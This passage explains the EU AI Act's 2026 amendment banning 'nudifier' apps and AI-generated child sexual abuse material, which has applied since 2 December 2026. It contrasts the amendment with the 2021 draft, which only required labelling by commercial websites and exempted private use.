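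Besides postponing things, the 2026 amendment added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, as European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced in June. The new restrictions also cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. They have applied since 2 December 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reported. The 2021 draft would have required a commercial website that made and published fake nudes to label them. This duty would not have applied to a pupil who did the same to a classmate, because the draft exempted people who use AI privately.
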